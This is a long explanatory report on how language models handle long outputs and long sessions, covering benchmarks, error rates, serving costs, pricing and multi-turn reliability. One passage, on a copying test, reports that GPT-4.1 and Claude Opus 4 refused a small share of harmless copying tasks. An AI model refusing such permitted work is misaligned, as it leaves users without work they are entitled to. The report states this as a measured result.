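Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 words added only about 2% more examples, yet the model's longest answers doubled.

Longer training examples were hard to get because developers often use existing models to write them, and those models had the same limit. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan each text and then write it paragraph by paragraph, giving it the earlier paragraphs each time. They produced 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words this way. Models trained on these examples could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single response.

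They measured this with a length score of 100 for an answer of the requested length, 50 for half that length, and 0 for a third or less. On requests for 4,000 words or more, GLM-4-9B scored 0 without the new examples and 80.3 with them. Its quality on the same requests, as rated by GPT-4o, rose from 71.9 to 77.3, but was still below its 86.2 for answers of under 500 words. Fewer than 100 of the new examples had 20,000 words or more, which probably explains the new limit.

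### Reinforcement learning for long writing

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example texts, so it can hardly write better long texts than the model that wrote the examples. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, instead trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning, using three rewards. The first was for length. If the task called for a 3,000-word essay, a text of 2,700 to 3,300 words earned full marks, and one of 1,350 words earned half. The second came from a model trained on human preferences between texts. The third checked the format and penalized repetition, because a model could otherwise reach the target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

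The table shows ratings on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests. A judge model compares each answer with those of six other models, and a higher rating means more wins.

| Training | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on long examples | 964 |
| Extra pretraining on books and reports, then fine-tuning | 971 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning before writing | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning before writing | 1,221 |
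| Extra pretraining, then reinforcement learning with reasoning | 1,447 |

Reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning, and beat it only when the model planned its text first. Qwen2.5-72B judged the texts and was also the starting point for the preference model used in training, so its ratings may favor the kind of text that the training rewarded. Human annotators also preferred the final model to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though they recorded more ties. Only 40 of the 100 requests were for more than 2,000 words, so the ratings provide little evidence about very long texts.

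### Skipped chapters, loops and forgotten instructions

A single sample can make a model look more reliable than it is. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same request five times and measured how much the output length varied. Its benchmark, VOLTBench, asks for texts of 5 to 500 chapters. The table shows results for 100 sections, with a target of about 20,000 words.

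| Model | Average words | Standard deviation, as share of average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2% |
| LongWriter 8B | 6,320 | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs hardly varied in length because it stopped after two sections every time. LongWriter 8B, a Llama model trained on the long examples described above, wrote the most but was very unpredictable and often got stuck repeating itself. Other models wrote the first few sections and then jumped to the last one. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections.

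VOLTBench also gives some sections their own instructions, such as to use a keyword, cover a theme or begin with a certain letter. Most models followed these in short texts. In texts of 500 sections, 100 of which had such instructions, no model got more than 40 of the 100 right.

Outputs are short partly because models stop when they could continue. As Qwen2.5 7B generated stories, He et al. blocked the token that ends the text until the last section, and made the next heading much more likely once a section was long enough. The average length rose from 445 words to 15,651, and a judge model rated the stories as highly as before. The method requires the number of sections and their headings in advance, so it suits a structured report better than a free-form essay.

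Most of these models are old, but the problems persist. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), a study of settings in generated fiction, dropped five open models after trial runs because their stories broke off, repeated themselves or switched language. In September 2026, Wan and Chen asked two recent models for 10,000-word stories in a single response (*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*). On the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of that length 74% of the time, compared with 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

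### Copying a long list of words

Chroma's repeated-words test requires no creativity or planning. The model has to copy a text exactly, such as "apple apple apple apples apple", in which one word differs from the rest. The texts range from 25 to 10,000 words, so the output grows with the input. The score is based on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the copy into the original (the edit distance), adjusted for length. A copy of a 10,000-word text that left out only the differing word would score almost perfectly, so Hong and colleagues also checked whether that word appeared in the right place.

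Every model did worse as the text got longer, and models were more likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early. Many models kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. At around 500 to 750 words, the Gemini models began to insert words that were not in the text. At 5,000 words, Qwen3 8B sometimes interrupted the task to write about needing a break and going to the beach. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89%, and Hong and colleagues excluded these refusals from the scores.

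The task is hard because thousands of places in the text look the same. A model can't find its place by looking for the words it has just written, as it can in ordinary text, so it has to keep count, which language models do poorly. Hong and colleagues also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and they tested models from 2025 and earlier. The test shows that a long output can collapse even when the task needs no knowledge, but it is a poor guide to how well a model writes a report.

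### Long outputs that a program can check

More practical tests require long outputs that have only one correct form. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on six such tasks, with outputs of up to about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. In one task, the model has to write out the route from one city to another, given a list of connections between cities. Each city has only one outgoing connection, so the model doesn't need to plan. Other tasks include turning a web page into a table, and searching for a travel plan by a fixed procedure while writing down every dead end.

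Earlier tests of long output, including two named LongGenBench, mostly combined separate pieces. In one, the model answers many unrelated questions in a single response. In the other, it writes texts that follow given rules, such as a year of diary entries. In LongProc, each step depends on the ones before it. The table shows average scores for two models of the same size, the second of which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

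| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 51.6 | 24.6 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o also got much worse at 8,000 tokens, far below its 128,000-token window. But the scores exaggerate how much length affects each step. In the route task, one wrong city makes the whole answer wrong, so a model with a constant error rate would still score lower on longer routes. However, Ye and colleagues also found more mistakes in the later parts of outputs, which a constant error rate would not produce.

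### Contradictions in stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had models write stories from 2,000 prompts that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. An ordinary program can't check whether a story is consistent, so another model, o4-mini, looked for 19 types of contradiction and had to quote both conflicting passages. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Average words | Errors per 10,000 words |
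| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

GPT-5's reported rate is about one contradiction in every eleven stories, but the real rate must be higher. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and their checker found only 550 of them. Two professional web novelists found 171, so human readers can't be relied on to catch these errors either. According to Wan and Chen, the released code also counts types of error rather than individual errors, so five wrong dates in one story count as one.

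A different judge gives very different numbers. Wan and Chen used the same error types and the same way of counting, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and found 5.4 errors per 10,000 words in GPT-5.6 Luna's single-response stories. That is almost 50 times the figure for the older GPT-5, and the newer model is very unlikely to be so much worse. DOME, a story-writing system that appears in both studies, had a rate of 1.0 in one and between 6.9 and 9.6 in the other, depending on the model it ran on. Rates from the same judge can rank models, but nobody knows how many contradictions the stories really contain.

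The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. Most involved the timeline or factual details such as names and quantities. A wrong date typically contradicted something established about 30% of the story's length earlier. In a 9,000-word story, that is 2,700 words, or about 3,600 tokens. Today's models can almost always retrieve a fact from that distance when asked for it. But while writing a story, the model has to detect without being asked that the current sentence depends on an earlier one.

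A model's token probabilities give some warning of contradictions in its writing. In two Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy was 12% and 19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. A program could use entropy to decide when the model should reread what it has written, but a difference of this size would cause many false alarms.

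### Stories as long as a book

A 100,000-word novel takes about 133,000 tokens, slightly more than one response can hold, so in the newest test at this length the models write chapter by chapter. Wan and Chen compared two ways of carrying information from one chapter to the next. In one, the model rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter. In the other, it keeps a structured record of the characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and can also search and correct earlier chapters.

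Wan and Chen first had to fix the measurement. When a judge read a whole book, it evidently missed more errors in longer books. The number it found hardly grew with length, so the error rate seemed to fall by about 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, comparing them with everything before. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, this time counting each one.

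| Story length (words) | With a summary | With a structured record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

In a single response, the model produced 8.0 contradictions at 10,000 words. With the structured record, the rate of contradictions was hardly higher at 100,000 words than at 10,000, but the total still grows with length. If contradictions are as frequent in the rest of the book as in its ending, a 100,000-word novel contains about 70. Writing quality scored around 9.2 out of 10 at every length, so a text can read well and still be inconsistent.

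### Do small errors add up?

A well-known argument holds that long outputs are bound to fail. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a version of it in 2023. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the result. The probability of getting *n* steps right is then *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the horizon, the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

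$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Most tokens do not count as separate steps, since a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. If every token did count, an answer of 100,000 tokens with 99.99% accuracy per token would have only about one chance in 22,000 of containing no mistake.

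The assumption that one mistake ruins everything is also too strong. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. The argument therefore applies best to tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out an encouraging consequence of the same formula, which is that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as long, and going from 99.9% to 99.95% doubles it again. Scores on a benchmark of short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task that models can finish is still growing fast.

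### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but after 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had kept a correct total in fewer than half of its runs.

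Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Each step was scored only on whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so earlier mistakes did not count against later steps. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect, so context length did not cause their decline. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

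Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text the way similar text usually continues, and a list full of mistakes usually continues with more. Using larger models reduced the errors caused by length, but not those caused by earlier mistakes. Asking a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result rather than to continue the pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more or less afresh. The second reason doesn't apply within a single response, where everything the model has written stays in view, so it is unclear how well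 reasoning limits the effect of earlier errors in one long output.

### How far reasoning can go in one response

In another version of the task, the model received many words at once and had to give the total in a single response. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words it could handle while being right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 fell below that threshold at four words. DeepSeek-R1, which is based on the same model but reasons first, handled more than 100. The table also shows the accuracy per step implied by the formula above.

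| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 points per step, but one can do 18 times as many steps as the other. These models are more than a year old. Adding numbers is also an easy case, because the order doesn't matter and a model can add them in small groups and check each group. Still, the result rules out the simplest form of the compounding argument, that every long output from a language model is bound to go wrong.

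### Why reasoning and prose may differ

GPT-5 can keep a running total through 2,000 steps, while newer models contradict themselves in a 10,000-word story. One reason is that a model can correct mistakes while reasoning. If it finds an error in a calculation, it can redo the step, and only the final answer counts. In a story, the earlier chapters are part of the final answer. If the model finds in chapter 12 that the dates in chapter 3 don't fit, it can't go back and change them in the same response, so it can only avoid such errors by planning more carefully before it starts.

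As Wu and colleagues trained their model, its planning grew longer at first and then leveled off. They suggest that once a plan is good enough, extending it amounts to drafting the text twice, which uses up space in the context window.

Training also gives a clearer signal for mathematics. A program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, so the model loses its reward for any mistake that changes the result. Wu and colleagues had no such check for prose and relied on a model of human preferences, which they say doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy. If professional novelists miss five out of six planted contradictions, a reward based on human preferences will rarely penalize contradictions.

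A story also has more to keep consistent than a calculation does. A step in a calculation often depends on only one or two earlier results, such as the running total, while a new sentence in a novel can conflict with anything the book has established. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 facts, and 499,500 among 1,000. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but the model has to recognize the few that could contradict each other.

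Other long outputs fall between these cases. A 50,000-token program has as many details to keep consistent as a story, but a compiler and tests can find many of the conflicts. A long report has no such tests, although a reader can check its figures and quotations against the sources one by one. It is as hard to check that the report's conclusion agrees with a claim made 40 pages earlier as it is to check the plot of a novel for consistency.

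## How do long inputs and long outputs compete for the same resources?

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, can read about seven times as much in one request as it can write. Its window of 1,050,000 tokens allows up to 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, citing OpenAI's model pages. OpenAI lists the same limits for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The two maximums add up to the whole window, so even the longest input leaves room for the longest answer. But each token of the answer takes more time and compute to produce when the input is long.

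### What counts as output

The 128,000 tokens also have to hold the model's reasoning before its answer, and users never see most of that reasoning. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens, it has 28,000 left for the answer, or about 21,000 words. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that developers can shorten the reasoning with an effort setting. They can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Providers also charge for reasoning tokens as output. In *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, Willison priced an April 2025 request to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 202,680 input tokens, 10,460 tokens for the visible answer and 1,859 for reasoning. His total of 62.989 cents matches a rate of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million answer or reasoning tokens.

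Willison usually tests a new model by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the results give an idea of how much the effort setting matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports what each drawing cost. Since the prompt is very short, dividing that cost by the price per output token gives the approximate number of output tokens.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
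| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 3,700 | 2,900 |
| Extra high | 6,800 | 4,400 |
| Max | 12,600 | 22,200 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. That holds here at the two lower settings, but at the highest setting the new model used about 75% more tokens. There was only one drawing per setting, so this is very little evidence.

### Why output caps are lower

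Output limits have risen much faster than input limits. In March 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 1,048,576 tokens and wrote at most 8,192. In April 2025, GPT-4.1 accepted about as many and wrote up to 32,768. The ratio of input to output limits fell from 128 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to about 32 for GPT-4.1, because the output limit quadrupled while the input limit barely changed.

One reason for the remaining gap is time. The cloud company Vercel lists GPT-6 Astra at 47 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 128,000 tokens takes 45 minutes, and one of 922,000 would take about five and a half hours, with the request occupying memory throughout. Another reason is the shortage of very long training examples described in the previous section. The cap probably doesn't reflect how well a particular model writes, because OpenAI's *Models* lists the same cap for four models with input prices from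 $0.10 to $10 per million tokens.

### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

A chip's calculation speed usually limits prefill, while the speed at which it reads its memory usually limits decoding.

The parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model from the section on attention fill 140 gigabytes. Suppose the model runs on a machine that has 1,000 gigabytes of memory, reads 8 terabytes per second, and performs 2 quadrillion operations per second. To write one token after a short prompt, the machine must read all the parameters, which takes 17.5 milliseconds. The calculation takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time. In prefill, the machine can use each parameter it reads for thousands of input tokens at once, which keeps the processors busy.

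Serving many users together makes decoding more efficient, because the machine can read the parameters once and generate a token for each user. But users with different texts need separate KV caches, all of which the machine has to store and read. The table shows the result for full attention, using the cache sizes calculated earlier. It ignores overheads and cache growth during the answer.

| Input per user (tokens) | Prefill | Time per output token, one user | Users that fit | Output tokens per second, all users |
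| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.8 seconds | 18 ms | 262 | 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 14 seconds | 22 ms | 26 | 210 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 minutes | 58 ms | 2 | 20 |

A single user with a million tokens of input waits about three times as long for each output token as one with 10,000. The machine's total output across all users falls much more, to a hundredth of what it was. Processing the input, called prefill, can also delay other users' answers if the same chips generate them. A provider can reduce this delay by processing a long input in pieces or by running prefill and generation on separate machines.

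In a test on a desktop computer, a model also read input much faster than it wrote output. Willison reports that Awni Hannun ran a 7B Qwen model with 120,000 tokens of input on an Apple M2 Ultra. The computer took 350 seconds to read the input, or about 340 tokens per second, and then wrote 31 tokens per second. Writing 120,000 tokens at that speed would take over an hour.

### What long requests cost

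OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the input rate and 1.5 times the output rate for the whole request, according to TrustList. The threshold probably comes from an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a window of 400,000 tokens and an output cap of 128,000, which leaves 272,000 for input.

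| Input tokens | Output tokens | Without surcharge | With surcharge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900,000 | 2,000 | $7.28 | $14.52 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | $4.02 | does not apply |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | $11.20 | $20.40 |
| 272,000 | 2,000 | $2.26 | does not apply |
| 273,000 | 2,000 | $2.26 | $4.49 |

The last two rows show that a thousand extra input tokens can double a bill, so trimming an input slightly over the threshold is worthwhile. A long output never triggers the surcharge by itself. A request with 200,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens ends with 328,000 tokens in the window and still costs the standard rate.

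These prices match the hypothetical machine's use of time well for short inputs but poorly for long ones. With 10,000 tokens of input per user, an output token takes about six times as much machine time as an input token, and its price is five times as high. With a million tokens of input, an output token takes nearly 70 times as much time, but the surcharge reduces the price ratio to 3.75. OpenAI's models may have much smaller caches than the full-attention model in the example, or ordinary requests may subsidize those that combine a very long input with a long answer.

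Anthropic used to have a similar surcharge. In August 2025, it charged $3 for input and $15 for output with Claude Sonnet 4, rising to $6 and $22.50 for requests above 200,000 tokens. These are the same multiples that OpenAI uses. On March 13, 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic now charged standard prices for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 across the full million-token context window. At the time, OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 above 272,000 tokens, and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000.

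Claude Fable 5.2 has the same base prices as GPT-6.2 Astra. If the flat rule also covers Fable, 900,000 tokens of input and a short answer cost $7.28 with Fable and $14.52 with Astra. But the same text may take more tokens with Claude. At 0.555 words per token for Claude and the usual 0.75 for Astra, reading a 450,000-word text costs about $6.50 with Fable and $9.60 with Astra. A 150,000-word text, which is below OpenAI's threshold, costs more with Fable, at about $2.16 compared with $1.60.

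### Prompt caching

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a contract that a user asks several questions about. With prompt caching, the provider stores the KV cache for that text and reuses it, so the model skips most of the prefill. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rates per million tokens are $10 to write a cache that lasts 30 minutes, $20 to write one that lasts 12 hours, and $0.40 to read from either. The read rate is 5% of the normal input price, down from 10% for GPT-6 Astra. All these rates double above 272,000 tokens.

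Suppose a user asks ten questions about a 900,000-token text and gets 2,000 tokens of output each time. Without caching, this costs $145.20. With a 30-minute cache, the first question costs $18.12 and each of the other nine costs $0.84, for a total of $25.68. The 30-minute cache becomes cheaper overall than no caching with the second question, and the 12-hour cache with the third.

Caching only works if the beginning of the request stays the same. A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so changing one word near the start invalidates the cache for nearly everything after it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* therefore recommends keeping the beginning unchanged and putting reusable instructions first. Putting documents before the question can also improve accuracy. In 2024, Anthropic's documentation said that placing the question at the end could improve answers by up to 30% in tests,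 especially with several complex documents.

Output gets no such discount, since the model still has to generate every token and read the stored keys and values each time. Suppose a model translates a codebase of 300,000 tokens into another programming language. If the translation is as long as the original, it exceeds the output cap and needs at least three requests. Three answers of 100,000 tokens cost $18 in output. Reading the codebase three times adds $14.40 without caching and $6.48 with a 30-minute cache. But at GPT-6 Astra's 47 tokens per second, each answer takes 35 minutes, so the cache could expire before the next request. The 12-hour cache would bring the total to $30.48, only slightly less than the $32.40 without caching. Each request also has only 28,000 output tokens left for reasoning, and to keep the translation consistent, later requests would need to include the parts already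 translated.

### Can extra reasoning make up for a long input?

Adding a few tokens to the start of an answer is sometimes enough to help a model use a long input. In December 2023, Claude 2.1 often failed to answer questions about a single sentence deep in a long document. When Anthropic made the answer begin with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose from 27% to 98%. Today's leading models rarely need this help to find a single fact, and on harder questions the benefit can be small. For example, reciting the evidence first raised GPT-4o's score on RULER's two-passage questions by 2.2 points at 128,000 tokens.

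Reasoning costs much more when the model has to check a whole document. In AbsenceBench, which Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues published in 2025, a model receives a text and a copy with parts removed, and has to say what is missing. Willison gives these scores:

| Model | Poetry | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 | 63.6 |
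| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention handles omissions poorly because a missing line has no key to attend to. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but both models still missed most of the omissions in code changes. These scores show that reasoning helps with a hard comparison. Because the documents were fairly short (the poems had 100 to 1,000 lines), they don't show how much of the accuracy lost to length reasoning can recover.

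The reasoning was often longer than the original document. If a model needs one token of reasoning for each token of text, the output cap prevents it from checking more than 128,000 tokens in one response, even though its context window holds several times as much. Checking a text of 100,000 tokens against a copy of similar length would cost $1.60 in input and at least $4 in reasoning with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model can use fewer reasoning tokens if it finds a way to compare large parts of the text without writing them out, but then it relies on attention to detect what is missing.

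Reasoning also seems to help less when the answer has to be long. LongProc's tasks require models to gather information from across the input and write it out in a fixed form. On the shortest outputs, R1-Distill-Llama 8B, which reasons before answering, scored 21.9 points higher than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. On the longest, of about 8,000 tokens, it scored only 2.2 points higher, but both models scored below 10 there, which left little room for a gap. Both are small models, one from 2024 and the other from early 2025, and the longest outputs were a sixteenth of what GPT-6.2 Astra can write. These results are therefore a weak basis for predicting how well a leading model would turn 900,000 tokens of documents into a 100,000-token report.

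## Do models stay reliable through long conversations and agent sessions?

Many long contexts build up over dozens or hundreds of turns as a user adds requests, or as an agent (a model that works with tools such as a web browser or a command line) reads files, runs tests and tries again. Recent models are very good at finding a single fact in such a history. They are less reliable when a user gives a request in pieces, and agents often stop too early once failed attempts fill the history.

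Unlike a finished document, a session's context keeps changing as the model works. It includes the model's own guesses, which look much like established facts, and tool output that may be out of date, such as a copy of a file the model has since edited. The user may also change an instruction without withdrawing the old one. The model often has to work out what still applies from the order of events.

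### Requests that arrive in pieces

Models can go wrong within a few turns, long before the context is large. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one instruction, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then adds the details one at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

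GPT-4o mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers tested 15 models, with ten conversations for each instruction. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. The table shows average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
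| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Math word problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

With the bulleted list, scores across all models and tasks averaged 5% below the original level, so the splitting lost little information. In conversation, they were 39% below it. Only the summary task involves long texts, so context length can't explain the drop. The models also had an advantage in conversation, because they could answer several times and the conversation ended as soon as one answer was right.

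To separate lost ability from lost consistency, Laban and colleagues compared the ten scores *S* for each instruction. They defined aptitude *A* as the 90th percentile of these scores, and unreliability *U* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

In conversation, the models' aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction scored about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but much less consistently.

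These measures probably exaggerate the contrast. On four of the six tasks, a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0. A model that succeeds in eight of ten runs on such a task and one that succeeds in only three both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude doesn't fall until almost every run fails, so a large loss of ability can appear entirely as an increase in unreliability.

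Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that solution when new details arrived. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The two reasoning models in the main test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, so they could include more assumptions.

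Reminders helped only somewhat. When the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every turn, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 with the original instructions.

### Newer models and their own earlier replies

Newer models still do worse when a request arrives in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that search a document collection before they answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest with both complete and split requests, but splitting lowered its average score by 5.4 points. Its scores fell significantly in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and question set. The effect looks much smaller than in 2025, but the tasks and scoring are different.

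Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a closer retest in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same six kinds of task with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older models. In about a third of the cases, the model solved the task from the complete instruction but failed in conversation, or scored at least 10 points lower there. That share overstates the net loss because it doesn't subtract the cases where the model did better in conversation. Models that scored higher on complete instructions did not necessarily hold up better in conversation.

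Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies harm its later answers. They kept the user's messages from each conversation, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller sample, the gain was 6.9 points. It was almost the same, 6.8 points, when the researchers repeated the word until each reply had its original length, so the improvement came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening them.

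The average gain is small partly because most replies do no harm, and some contain useful work. But a single bad reply can decide the outcome. In 237 conversations that had gone wrong, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them, although most replacements changed nothing. With about six attempts per conversation, some would succeed by luck, but in a check with Qwen3 14B, the replacements helped more than rerunning the conversation.

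Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B to hold back its answer in the early turns, then respond as if the whole request had come in one message. The model's accuracy on instructions split across several messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. It learned from its own answers to single-message requests, so it already had much of the necessary ability and mainly had to stop answering too early.

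Results from real conversations are harder to interpret than results from split instructions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question of a conversation, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third, then stayed at around 60. Some of that drop may occur simply because the follow-up questions are harder than the first.

### Remembering facts, and forgetting old ones

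An assistant that talks to someone for months also has to remember what they told it. The LongMemEval benchmark tests this. Chroma's 2025 study used its questions about past chats, and every model tested did much better when given only the relevant excerpts than when given the full history.

GPT-5 was quite stable in a newer test, *MIRAGE* (2026), which covers personal assistants that handle images as well as text. It kept 94% of its correct answers when the conversation grew from its starting state to a depth marked "80k", presumably 80,000 tokens. This stability doesn't come only from attention to the conversation, because the model also had lookup tools, which it used in a quarter of its recorded calls in another of the test's conversation states.

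Facts that change are harder for models to remember, because every old value is a near-copy of the current one. Researchers use the term "interference" for earlier values disrupting recall of the latest. The softmax calculation in the section on falling accuracy suggests why this happens, since three near-copies can take about half of the attention away from the right value. The model also has to use the order in which the values appeared to answer correctly.

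Current models handle at least a few such changes without trouble. On October 22, 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, tested five models with context windows of about a million tokens. It generated artificial coding sessions full of file contents, search results and test logs, and asked four questions at the end of each.

| Question | What the session contained |
| --- | --- |
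| What is the ticket number? | The number, and an unrelated ticket with two digits swapped |
| What is the setting's latest value? | Changes from 4 to 8, 16 and 14, and a value of 6 for another service |
| May the agent edit a file in the billing folder? | An early instruction not to touch that folder |
| How many full test runs failed? | Three failures, far apart, among runs that passed |

The models were GPT-6 Luna, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all at low reasoning effort. They answered the first three questions correctly every time, in sessions of up to about 900,000 tokens. Only three of the models ran at that length, in three sessions each.

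Counting the failures was much harder. The models counted correctly in 10 of 15 sessions (67%) at about 20,000 tokens, 6 of 15 (40%) at about 80,000 and 4 of 15 (27%) at about 600,000. With so few sessions, the size of the decline is uncertain. Still, five wrong counts out of 15 at 20,000 tokens is poor for a model with a million-token window. The models might do better with more reasoning, and a real agent could search its logs with a program rather than count from memory.

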